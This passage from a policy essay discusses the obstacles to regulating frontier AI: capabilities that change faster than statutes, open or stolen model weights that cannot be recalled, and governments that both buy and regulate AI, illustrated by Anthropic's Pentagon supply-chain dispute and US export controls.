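Regulators had decades to learn about aircraft and medicines, which changed more slowly than AI. Amodei points out that AI models could hardly program four years ago, but now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. Over the two years of a single Congress, that would be six doublings, or a 64-fold increase. A bill's list of dangerous abilities could be badly out of date by the time it passed.

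Even companies struggle to keep their own proposals current. In October, critics asked why Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than Amodei's essays. Anthony Cimino replied for the company, in a response quoted by Mowshowitz, that some of the ideas about pacing were so new that it had not yet worked out how to put them into law. The essay that set out those ideas was then about five weeks old.

This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against regulation. An AI law could define the goal and the regulator's powers and let the regulator update the tests, much as the 1954 reactor law left the details of "adequate protection" to the Atomic Energy Commission. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and its supervisor has 60 days to reverse them. Larger revisions often take a few months. That is still slow compared with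 AI development, but a required delay between generations of models would give regulators time to catch up.

### Models that anyone can copy

The FAA can ground an aircraft, and a manufacturer can withdraw a drug, but nobody can reliably recall a model after its weights have spread. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are catching up with American ones, so a strict American rule would not keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long.

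Theft can have the same effect as open release. Belfield cites RAND's five levels of security for protecting model weights. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but in 2024 no developer had reached it, let alone the levels needed to stop a hostile state.

Regulators can still act before a developer releases a model's weights. Training a large model requires a large data centre, so an authority could require the developer to store the weights securely during training and test the model before release. Criminals who copied a large model would need many chips to run thousands of copies, although a single copy might be enough to give advice about a weapon. If open models stay several months behind closed ones, governments and companies could use those months to repair software or prepare defences against abilities that appear first in closed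 models. Early warning is therefore valuable even where a permanent ban would fail.

### A government that buys what it regulates

Governments want frontier AI for their own armed forces and intelligence agencies, and they compete with other governments to have the best systems. The same officials may therefore want developers to be cautious about what they let the public do with a model, but to place fewer limits on government use.

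Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

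According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A safety regulator might want developers to have that ability. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which a military customer could see as a threat to its operations. A precaution required by one part of the government could therefore make a developer unacceptable to another.

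The US government has also been regulating without clear rules. Its export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks in the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The government can therefore hold back a frontier model quickly. But a company that depends on officials for contracts and for permission to release its products may hesitate to oppose them. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether officials are acting for safety or for another reason.

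The courts provide some protection. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A safety law could provide more protection by stating the grounds for blocking a model and letting the developer appeal after the block takes effect. The government could also help by refusing to buy from developers that fail independent safety tests.

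The government also had conflicting roles in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it up. Congress could similarly give the power to block AI models to an agency that neither buys nor promotes AI. The FRONTIER Act would instead give that power to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department is also meant to promote American business.
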